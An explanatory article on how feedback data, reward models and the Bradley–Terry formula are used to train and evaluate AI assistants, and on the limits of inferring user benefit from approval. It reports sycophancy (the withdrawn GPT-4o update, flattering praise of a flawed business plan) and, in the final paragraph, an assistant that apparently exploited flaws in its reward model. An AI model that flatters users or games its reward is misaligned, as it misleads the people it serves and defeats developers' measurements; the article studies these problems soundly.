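# Predicting what users want from AI responses, and testing whether their satisfaction tracks benefit

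## What feedback data record and what is inferred from them

Companies that develop AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep records, called feedback data, of how people evaluate or react to what the assistants write. Paid raters choose between two drafts, and some users press a thumbs-up button. Many more users give feedback without meaning to, by correcting the assistant, copying a paragraph or coming back the next day.

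Developers use feedback data to train new versions of an assistant and to decide whether a version is good enough to release. Both uses require inferring from a recorded act, such as a click, that the user liked the response, would like similar responses, or benefited from it. The record supports some of these inferences much better than others.

### How feedback shapes an assistant

A language model that has had only its initial training on a large body of text does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this initial training, names George W. Bush but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush,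 gives his dates in office and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and human feedback was central to it for some years.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three steps. First, developers train a language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Then they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response by predicting how much people will like it. Finally, the language model writes several responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

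The reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person preferred. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on responses from many language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Training adjusts the scores the reward model gives the two responses so that the gap between them fits the label, most often using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

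The label in this pair is a single bit of information. GPT-4's answer was more up to date than the other answer (Zuma left office in 2018), but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious. Any of these differences could have determined the preference, and the label would be the same. The label is also purely relative. Lambert points out that people can rank two responses when both are right or both are wrong, so the preferred response isn't necessarily good. For such reasons he calls the reward signal a proxy at best, meaning a quantity that developers optimise in place of the one they care about.

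Human feedback is now one of several signals used to train assistants. On mathematics and some other tasks, a program can check the answer, and developers reward correct answers directly. Developers also write down how the assistant should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model, and the weight given to whether users like the answers can change from one update to the next.

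Developers often prompt a large language model (LLM) to rate or compare responses in place of a person, largely because this "LLM judge" is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. The claim about consistency needs some qualification, since he also cites research that found language models to be inconsistent evaluators that prefer their own responses to those of other models. An LLM judge can replace a human rater only to the extent that someone has checked its verdicts against people's.

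Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, draws on most of these sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes post-training aimed at the values in the constitution, and says that paid workers help through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and says that chats may enter training if users send feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise allow it. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to rank possible responses, and these rankings can help train later versions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, that human feedback still has a central role in post-training.

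### The kinds of feedback data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a cover letter. Developers could get any of the following records.

| Kind of record | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The assistant shows two drafts and the user picks the second. | Whether either draft was good enough to send |
| Numerical rating | A paid rater gives the draft 4 out of 5. | Whether another rater's 4 means the same |
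| Thumbs | The user presses thumbs-down. | Which part of the draft was at fault |
| Written comment | The user types "too formal" in a feedback box. | How formal the letter should have been |
| Follow-up message | The user replies, "No, I left that job in 2023." | Whether the rest of the draft was fine |
| Edit or copy | The user copies one paragraph and rewrites its first line. | Why she left the other paragraphs behind |
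| Return visit | The user comes back two days later with another application. | Whether the first letter worked, or she had no better option |
| Survey | A month later, a questionnaire asks how useful the assistant has been. | Which conversations she had in mind |

Comparisons, ratings, thumbs up or down, comments and survey answers are explicit feedback, which means judgements that users give when asked. Follow-up messages, copied paragraphs and return visits are implicit feedback, which means reactions from which the developer infers a judgement without asking for one. Explicit feedback comes only from people who chose to respond, and they may differ from those who didn't. Implicit feedback covers far more of what users do, but inferring a judgement from it takes more steps.

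Satisfaction can also be inferred from follow-up messages, though some are stronger evidence than others. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme with one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, says the response was wrong, says what was wrong and how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. A correction is fairly clear evidence of a fault. Rephrasing is weaker evidence, because a user may reword a request after a bad answer or after a good one that helped her realize what she wanted. In the paper's title, such feedback is described as "noisy as a learning signal".

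Much of the training literature nevertheless concentrates on pairwise comparisons. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers on how people instruct learning systems, whether through choices, demonstrations, corrections, scores or plain language. They consider pairwise comparison a very limited form of feedback. Comparisons are easy to collect and to fit a model to, which partly explains their popularity, but a user who finds a response accurate but wrong in tone can only choose the other response, without giving the reason.

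Developers also use feedback data to compare whole versions of an assistant. In an A/B test, users randomly get one of two versions and the developer compares their reactions. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the assignment is random, a difference in reactions larger than chance would produce comes from the version, not from who used it. But the test still measures only those reactions, so if version B gets more thumbs-up than version A, developers can conclude only that B causes more thumbs-up.

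### Choice, approval, satisfaction and benefit

A user who plans to open a mobile dog-grooming business asks an assistant for comments on her plan. She expects one groomer to handle fifteen appointments a day at an hour and a half each, which is twenty-two and a half hours of work. In an eight-hour day she could manage five appointments, so her income would be a third of what she expects. In one possible response, the assistant praises the idea, calls the market promising and suggests a name for the van. In another, it does the multiplication and tells her that the plan cannot work as it stands.

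Suppose she sees both responses and chooses the praise. Her choice establishes only that she preferred this praise to this criticism on that occasion.

Approval is a favourable rating or choice that she gives at or soon after the time of use. Her choice of the praise counts as approval, but so would a favourable rating of a response shown on its own. If she had seen only the criticism, she might well have given it a thumbs-up, grateful that someone had caught the error. She can approve of both responses but prefer only one, so a developer who has only comparisons cannot tell whether the response she passed over was bad or was good and lost narrowly.

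Satisfaction is how content she is with the interaction, and approval is one imperfect measurement of it. She may press thumbs-down in irritation, then spend the evening reworking her prices and end up content with the conversation. She may also be delighted and press nothing. A survey the next day would also measure her satisfaction, but at a later time, and could easily produce a different result.

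Benefit is the effect of the interaction on something that matters to her, measured separately from her approval. Here it might be whether she borrows money for a van that can never pay for itself. The praise probably harms her if she acts on it, and the criticism probably helps, but the wording alone doesn't establish either effect. If she had already decided against the business and wanted some encouragement after a bad week, the praise may do her no harm. Even accurate criticism harms her if it discourages her into dropping a plan that a second groomer and higher prices would have saved. An evaluator who assumes that blunt responses are beneficial is still using a proxy, with bluntness in place of approval.

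The praise in this example is sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating users when an independent judgement would serve them better, so agreeing with a sound plan is not sycophancy. Nobody can detect sycophancy from approval data alone, because those data don't record what would have served the user better. Flattery is the most obvious form, but OpenAI also included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions when it described the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The company acknowledged that user feedback can favour the more agreeable response.

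Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or to lead the user to act against their own values. Among Claude conversations on which users had sent feedback, those that the researchers' system flagged as having moderate or severe potential of this kind received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. The researchers mostly could not see what happened to these users afterwards, so the finding concerns a risk of harm rather than confirmed harm. It is still a reason to doubt that a thumbs-up is evidence of benefit.

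### Predicting, explaining and checking

People who work with feedback data may be trying to predict which response users will choose or approve of. They may also be trying to explain a preference by identifying the properties of the response that produced it, such as its accuracy, length or agreement with the user, or to check whether the responses people prefer benefit them. Success at prediction is the easiest to demonstrate, because a researcher can hold back some of the labels and count how many the model gets right. A high count doesn't show why people preferred those responses or whether the responses benefited them.

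A model can predict people's choices accurately without identifying the reason for them. Suppose that a dataset holds 1,000 preference pairs, that people always chose the more accurate response, and that the more accurate response was also the longer one in 900 pairs. A model that always picks the longer response will be right 90 per cent of the time, and its developer may conclude that users like long answers. But in the other 100 pairs, people chose the shorter response because it was more accurate. An assistant trained to maximise the model's score would learn to pad its answers. Testing the model on held-back labels from the same dataset would not expose the mistake, because the more accurate response is usually longer there too.

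Real choices are similarly hard to interpret. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that users requested truthfulness more than any other value, yet sometimes picked the answer with more errors. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and cared more about something else in the answer. The choices alone cannot show which, and a model could predict them equally well in either case. The distinction matters because users who miss errors need help checking facts, whereas knowingly trading accuracy for warmth or clarity reveals something about a user's priorities.

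Feedback data can also help explain people's preferences without predicting their individual choices well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, found stable differences in how much weight people gave to particular features of a response. But with only a short history for each person, individual estimates were hard to reproduce, and adding personal information improved the ranking of responses only slightly on average. The paper recommends evaluating reports of people's preferences according to how the reports will be used, which seems right for feedback data generally.

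Feedback data usually can't show whether a response benefited the user, because they don't include what happened afterward. A reward model trained on thousands of conversations about business plans might predict almost perfectly that owners of weak plans will choose praise, but its data don't record which owners later lost their savings. Neither ten times as many labels nor a better explanation of why owners prefer praise would fill that gap. Researchers would have to find out what owners did after the conversation and compare those who received praise with similar owners who received a different response.

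## Collecting ratings and comparisons

Anyone who collects explicit feedback has to choose the raters, the prompts, the responses to compare, the question, the rating scale and when to ask. Three well-known sources of preference data differ on most of these points. In PRISM, the source of the South African example above, paid participants rated answers by many models and filled in profiles of themselves. On LMArena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. For Community Alignment, researchers prompted a single model to give diverse answers and asked people to choose among them.

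### Whose judgement, and on which prompts

Companies often hire trained annotators and give them written guidelines on what counts as a good response. The guidelines make the labels more uniform, but the labels then partly reflect the criteria in the guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study of Meta's AI assistant, that such annotators may not share everyday users' priorities.

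*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes a design meant to show differences between people. They recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and gave them no definition of a good response. Two samples roughly matched the UK and US populations on age, ethnicity and gender, and 33 national studies covered other countries. Every rating is linked to the participant's profile, so researchers can check whether older and younger people prefer different answers, or reweight the ratings to fit another population. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

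LMArena's votes come from people who chose to visit a website for comparing chatbots, who probably differ from people who use a chatbot for tasks like writing to a landlord. Nobody can correct for this difference without knowing who the visitors are. A high rank on LMArena is good evidence that its visitors like a model's answers to the prompts they typed there, but much weaker evidence about what other people like.

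PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, but the researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The researchers wanted topics on which people disagree, and their instructions did change what people talked about. The mix of topics in PRISM is therefore a poor guide to what people ordinarily ask an assistant, and a developer who trains on the whole dataset will probably give controversy more weight than users do.

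Other projects show raters prompts that someone else wrote. Several people can then judge the same pair, which lets researchers measure disagreement, but each rater has to guess what the original user wanted. People who judge answers to their own questions know what they wanted, but may be asking because they don't know the subject. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had paid workers ask about topics they had probably heard of but did not know well. The answers usually contained no errors that would be obvious to such readers, and the researchers think this made the workers' preferences hard to predict. Two recent language models predicted those preferences from the text only slightly better than chance.

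### Which responses people compare

At the start of a PRISM conversation, up to four of the 21 models answered the opening prompt. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and from the second turn on, participants rated two answers from that model. Kirk and colleagues found that these answers were more alike in style and content than answers from different models, and that their scores were closer together. Developers who make pairs by running one model twice face the same problem, because many of their labels will be choices between nearly identical answers.

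Community Alignment dealt with this by asking its model for varied answers. Suppose a user asks whether to move back home to care for a parent. Two ordinary answers might both be cautious lists of pros and cons, whereas a varied set could include one answer that puts family duty first and another that puts the user's career first. People's choices could then reveal a preference that the ordinary pair would not show. But an assistant might never give some of these answers without being asked for variety, so the choices are less useful for predicting how users will react to the assistant as it is. LMArena's visitors compare answers that models give without such prompting, though two models usually differ in many ways at once.

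PRISM instructed every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not drive the ratings. It therefore offers little evidence on whether people like long answers, because a dataset can only measure preferences about features that vary in it.

### The question, the scale and the moment

Small changes in the question can change what a label means. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker et al., 2025) asked raters which of two responses was more helpful. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked which answer people would prefer to receive. The owner of the dog-grooming business could reasonably call the criticism more helpful and still prefer to receive the praise. A developer who pools labels from both questions would wrongly treat these judgements as contradictory.

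The choice of scale involves a similar trade-off. PRISM's participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on it. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but can't do the reverse, and because ratings also record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. They concede that a slider demands more thought, adds noise, and makes one person's scores hard to compare with another's. People may also keep giving the same score. Chang and colleagues noticed that workers who rated answers from 1 to 5 rarely changed their score within a session, and added a question asking whether each answer was better than the last.

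Asking people which answer is better and by how much is a reasonable compromise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people could say that either answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same.

A developer can ask for ratings after each response or at the end of the conversation. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser tool for donating chats to researchers that allows both. Its designers point out that rating each response as it arrives gives finer detail and spares users from rereading the conversation. But users give these ratings before they have tried the recipe or run the code. A rating at the end covers the whole exchange but mixes good turns with bad ones. In the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for conversational systems, users rated each conversation from 1 to 5 after it ended. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*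 (2019) found that longer conversations got higher scores, which could be because users preferred long conversations or because they kept talking when they were already satisfied.

Feedback buttons in consumer products involve all these decisions. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and examined how the interface had changed by May 2024. In 2023, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a comment box with checkboxes based on whether the response was helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, thumbs-down opened a list of complaints to choose from, and ChatGPT sometimes asked users to pick between two responses. Anthropic's and Google's assistants had similar features. A list makes complaints easy to count, but it steers users towards the problems its designer thought of.

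Among the survey's respondents, 76 per cent had used the thumbs buttons and 29 per cent had written comments. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to help develop AI or to report how well ChatGPT handled their own task; social and ethical concerns were the least common motive on the list. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this largely to the interface. They may be right, but they did not compare it with a different interface, and perhaps most people care more about whether ChatGPT works.

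Users also could not revise their feedback after sending it. If someone gave a cover letter a thumbs-up and an employer later found a false claim in it, the rating would stay positive. The buttons were meant for judging the response in front of the user, and none of the options that Cooper and Zafiroglu describe was specifically for reporting the results of using it.

### People who give no feedback

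Most users press neither the thumbs-up nor the thumbs-down button. Papers often put the share who do at only 1–3 per cent, but the evidence for this figure is thin. Chang and colleagues take it from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, who give no data of their own and cite only one source in that sentence, a May 2024 blog post by Nebuly. Nebuly helps businesses collect feedback on language models, so it has a commercial reason to stress how rare such feedback is. Neither group of researchers explains who did the counting or what they counted. An early 2025 announcement of a Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), put the share at less than 1 per cent.

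Better evidence comes from researchers who counted feedback in systems they had deployed. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, did this for a coding assistant used inside Google, and Han and colleagues did the same for Meta's assistant. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports counts for an earlier public chatbot from Meta, and *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports them for an Alexa Prize system.

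| System | Feedback | Counted per | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | Turn | 0.6% |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | Conversation | 2% |
| Meta AI | "Love" reaction | Model message | 0.1% |
| BlenderBot 3, larger version | Thumbs-up | Model message | 4% |
| Alexa Prize system | Score from 1 to 5 | Conversation with three or more user turns | 43% |

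The Alexa Prize asked people directly and has by far the highest share, but these systems differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of asking. The percentage of users who give ratings also can't be used as the percentage of responses that get rated. In the Google sample, 372 developers gave about 200 thumbs ratings in about 120 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most about 120 developers, or a third, gave a rating, and the number may be much smaller if a few developers gave most of them.

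A low response rate does harm mainly because the people who respond aren't typical. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses and 80 per cent of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users press thumbs-up 1 per cent of the time, the developer gets 80 ups from 8,000 responses. If dissatisfied users, who are more motivated, press thumbs-down 4 per cent of the time, the developer gets 80 downs from 2,000 responses. The measured approval rate is then 50 per cent instead of 80.

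Now suppose that dissatisfied users press the button only 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because a redesign made it harder to find or because the assistant now apologises so politely that complaining feels rude. There are now 40 downs, and approval rises to 67 per cent although as many people are satisfied as before. An A/B test might not catch this, because a new version that apologises would cause the higher approval rate by making dissatisfied users less likely to press the button.

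In general, if a share *s* of responses satisfy, satisfied users press up with probability *u*, and dissatisfied users press down with probability *d*, then

apparent approval = *su* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

This equals *s* only when *u* and *d* are the same, or when everyone or no one is satisfied. The standard correction is to weight each judgement by one divided by the probability of receiving it. In the first case above, each thumbs-up then counts as 100 responses and each thumbs-down as 25. The 80 thumbs-up represent 8,000 responses and the 80 thumbs-down represent 2,000, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 80 per cent.

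The developer has to know *u* and *d* but can't work them out from the button presses. Eighty ups and 80 downs would also result if half the responses were satisfying and everyone pressed 1.6 per cent of the time. The weights also go out of date. If dissatisfied users now press only 2 per cent of the time and the developer still assumes 4, the developer will count the 40 downs as only 1,000 dissatisfying responses. Estimated satisfaction will then be 89 per cent, which is further from the truth than the estimate before the press rate fell.

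Developers usually know other things about users, such as their country or how often they use the product, and can weight ratings to account for each group's response rate. This corrects for frequent users rating more often, a pattern Cooper and Zafiroglu found in their survey, but not for dissatisfied people rating more often than satisfied people in the same group. Weighting also can't recover the views of a group that never gives ratings. When each thumbs-up stands for 100 responses, a few extra ones noticeably change the estimate.

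A better approach is to pick conversations at random, ask those users directly, and try hard to get answers from nearly all of them. This gives an estimate of satisfaction that doesn't depend on who chose to press a button, and it can be used to work out *u* and *d*. These surveys should be occasional, since Chang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction.

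### How people read and judge

Even people who do respond may not have read everything. To record which words each person saw, De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had 300 paid participants reveal it with the mouse. Three people judged each pair. Participants skipped more of the text as a response went on, especially in the response they rejected. They may therefore penalize an error in the last paragraph less than the same error in the first line, and training an assistant on their labels would then do less to correct errors at the end of its responses.

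Participants reread some of the text in 54 per cent of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. People who reread were more likely to agree with one another, but those who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree, probably because those pairs were hard to choose between. Overall agreement was modest, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

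Response order can also affect the result. Chang and colleagues found that people read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one and concentrated on different parts of each. De Langis and colleagues randomised the positions and found no tendency to choose either side, so uneven reading doesn't necessarily produce uneven choices. Developers should randomise anyway, because it is easy and stops any position effect from favouring one model. Raters who always click on the left will still produce random labels, but developers can identify them by showing some pairs twice in opposite orders.

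*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats repeated questions as diagnostic tests. If a person's choice changes with the order of the options, she may have misunderstood the task or be making minimal effort. If it changes when the researcher rewords the item, this suggests that she formed the preference on the spot. If it changes when she sees the identical item later, this suggests that she never had a real opinion. The paper also compares answers to different items on the same underlying value, where inconsistency is harder to interpret because a person may hold a genuine view that she hasn't fully worked out. Consistent judgements can still be poor ones, since someone who always picks the longer response will pass most of these tests.

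*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people repeat their judgements. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. With so few people and comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

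An agreement rate of 68 per cent would limit how accurately any model could predict the labels. Assume that each person has a stable preference in every pair and that each judgement independently matches it with probability *r*. Two judgements agree when both match the preference or neither does, so *r*² + (1 − *r*)² = 0.68, which gives *r* = 0.8. A model that predicted everyone's stable preferences perfectly would then match only 80 per cent of the labels, and a developer who reported 90 per cent on similar data ought to suspect a mistake.

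Some pairs are much harder to judge than others. Slight preferences proved less stable than strong ones, and the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner but also easier. Developers choosing between two good versions of an assistant will mostly see slight preferences, and a high score on the clear cases is weak evidence of how well a model will predict them.

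## Fitting a model that predicts preferences

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for training reward models, converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person will choose one over the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Start by giving each response a positive strength, and assume that its chance of winning is its share of the two responses' combined strength. A response with strength 3 then beats a response with strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is inconvenient for training, so write each one as exp(*r*), where the score *r* can be any number. Then

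P(A beats B) = exp(*rA*) / (exp(*rA*) + exp(*rB*)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*rA*) gives the usual form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*rA* − *rB*))).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Software does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice:

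loss = ln(1 + exp(−(*r* of the chosen response − *r* of the rejected response))).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if A wins and 1.31 if B wins. A model that always predicts 50–50 has a loss of 0.69.

Each label pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, so a win for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27 and a win for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the pushes cancel out at this gap because the prediction matches the observed share. If all 100 choose A, the pushes never cancel out, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

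Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73 per cent, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't establish how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. A cover letter that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1, and may only be the best of several bad letters. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps scores centred, but this sets the zero point by convention and adds no information about quality.

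The basic formula doesn't allow for ties. Developers can drop them, count a tie as half a win for each response, or add a third outcome that becomes more likely as the scores get closer. Dropping ties discards the evidence that people found two responses equally good.

It also treats a slight preference like a strong one. A common remedy is to subtract a margin from the gap between the scores before computing the loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the loss for the pair above when A wins rises from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues sorted the differences between people's slider ratings into four bands with margins from 0 to 1, a scheme they took from Meta's Llama 2. Meta found that margins improved predictions for clearly different responses and worsened them for similar ones.

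### From a leaderboard to a reward model

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each language model one score. On its scale, a language model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of votes between the two. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

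This prediction can fail. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the method needs representative votes, preferences that carry over from one opponent to the next, and enough matches to link all the models. They found that 205 of 243 public models had, without official notice, nearly stopped appearing in matches, which weakens the links between old models and new ones.

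A reward model has to score individual responses, including ones that nobody has compared, so developers train a language model to compute the scores. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number, then feed in the prompt, any earlier conversation and a single response. They score both responses in a pair this way, put the two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

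The model's only input is text, so it has no information about who is asking unless developers add a profile. It scores each response without access to the alternative. It also can't look up facts, so it depends on what the underlying language model already learned. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was good at mathematics judged mathematical answers better than some reward models ten times the size. When two people make opposite choices between the same responses, the model receives identical text both times and can only predict a probability in between.

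Some newer reward models are generative, meaning they write an assessment of the responses before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models that output only a single number did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative ones improved more with size.

### Measuring the fit

The simplest test is held-out accuracy, the share of pairs kept out of training in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so a narrow miss counts the same as a confident mistake.

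AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the model's probabilities separate pairs in which the first response won from pairs in which it lost. If one pair of each kind is picked at random, AUC is the chance that the model gave the first response a higher probability of winning in the pair it won. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) removed questions with objectively correct answers from seven datasets, trained reward models on the rest, and got an average AUC of 0.766.

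A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses win. Among pairs where it gives one response a 73 per cent chance, that response should win about 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy and AUC unchanged, but it turns a prediction of 73 per cent into one above 99.99 per cent. If the other response wins, the loss is 10 instead of 1.31. Anyone using the probabilities, for instance to estimate how many users will prefer a new version, needs to check calibration separately.

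Developers should keep all pairs from one prompt together when they split the data into training and test sets. A PRISM participant who rated four answers to one prompt produced six pairs. If "A beats B" and "B beats C" are in the training set and "A beats C" is in the test set, the model can get the last one right without learning anything that applies to other prompts. Pairs from one person should also stay together, because they share that person's topics and tastes. Verhoeven and colleagues split their data by user, and their reward models were at most 65 per cent accurate on PRISM and 72 per cent on Community Alignment.

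Whether such figures are good depends on how much people disagree. If 72 per cent of people prefer A to B, a model that doesn't know who is choosing can do no better than always predict A, which is right 72 per cent of the time. The following example compares factual questions, where nearly everyone picks the correct answer, with pairs of responses that differ only in tone.

| | Factual questions | Matters of taste |
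|---|---|---|
| People who choose the more popular response | 95% | 72% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 95% | 72% |
| Chance that two people agree | 91% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the possible gain over guessing | 44% | 91% |

The same 70 per cent accuracy is poor for the factual questions but close to the limit for the matters of taste, so an overall figure that mixes the two can hide serious weakness on the factual questions.

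Developers can estimate the ceiling by having several people judge the same pairs, but average agreement only narrows it to a range. Suppose two people agree 60 per cent of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 72 per cent of them prefer the more popular response, so the ceiling is 72 per cent, as in the table. But if people are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement is still 60 per cent and the ceiling is also 60 per cent. Developers need enough judgements per pair to tell these cases apart.

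### How well reward models predict people's choices

RewardBench 2 is a widely used test with 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best model that Malik and colleagues reported scored 84.1 per cent overall. It scored 98 per cent at spotting responses that stayed on topic, but only 66 per cent at spotting those that obeyed exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

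One part of the test covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and keeps the gaps among the correct ones small. If it scored "red" far above "green", an assistant trained with it would learn to give less varied answers for no benefit.

However, RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a model can recognise a correct or appropriate response. Programs, language models and the researchers determined its labels, without votes from ordinary users. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested generative reward models and general-purpose language models on RewardBench 2 and on human votes from a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), using two responses at a time. Accuracy ranged from 83 to 93 per cent on RewardBench 2 and from 60 to 70 per cent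 on the human votes.

Models that were better at recognising good answers were not reliably better at predicting votes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92 per cent on RewardBench 2 and 63 per cent on the votes, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90 and 70. An older reward model in *WildReward* (2026) scored 90 per cent on the original RewardBench and 61 per cent on PPE's human votes. Disagreement between people surely explains part of the shortfall, but we can't tell how much from a dataset with a single vote per pair. We would need repeated votes on each pair to know whether 70 per cent on such data is mediocre or close to the best achievable.

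### Whether a better score produces a better assistant

Developers use reward models in two main ways, and benchmark scores are far more informative for best-of-N sampling, in which an assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks one, than for the other. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they chose, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

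Training an assistant with a reward model is different because the assistant changes in response to the scores and can start producing answers unlike any in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained assistants with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 per cent on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good assistants. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped, apparently because they and the assistant were built from differently post-trained versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train their own, instead of using that model directly.

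*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, reported that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can account for individual users' preferences, compared how reward models ranked on three benchmarks with how they ranked in use. Even for the best benchmark, the rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for training. The reported correlations are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be with only six reward models, so they may be very imprecise.

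Lai and colleagues suggest a possible reason why benchmark scores can mislead. They trained the same assistant separately with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The reward models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the assistant trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, apparently by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

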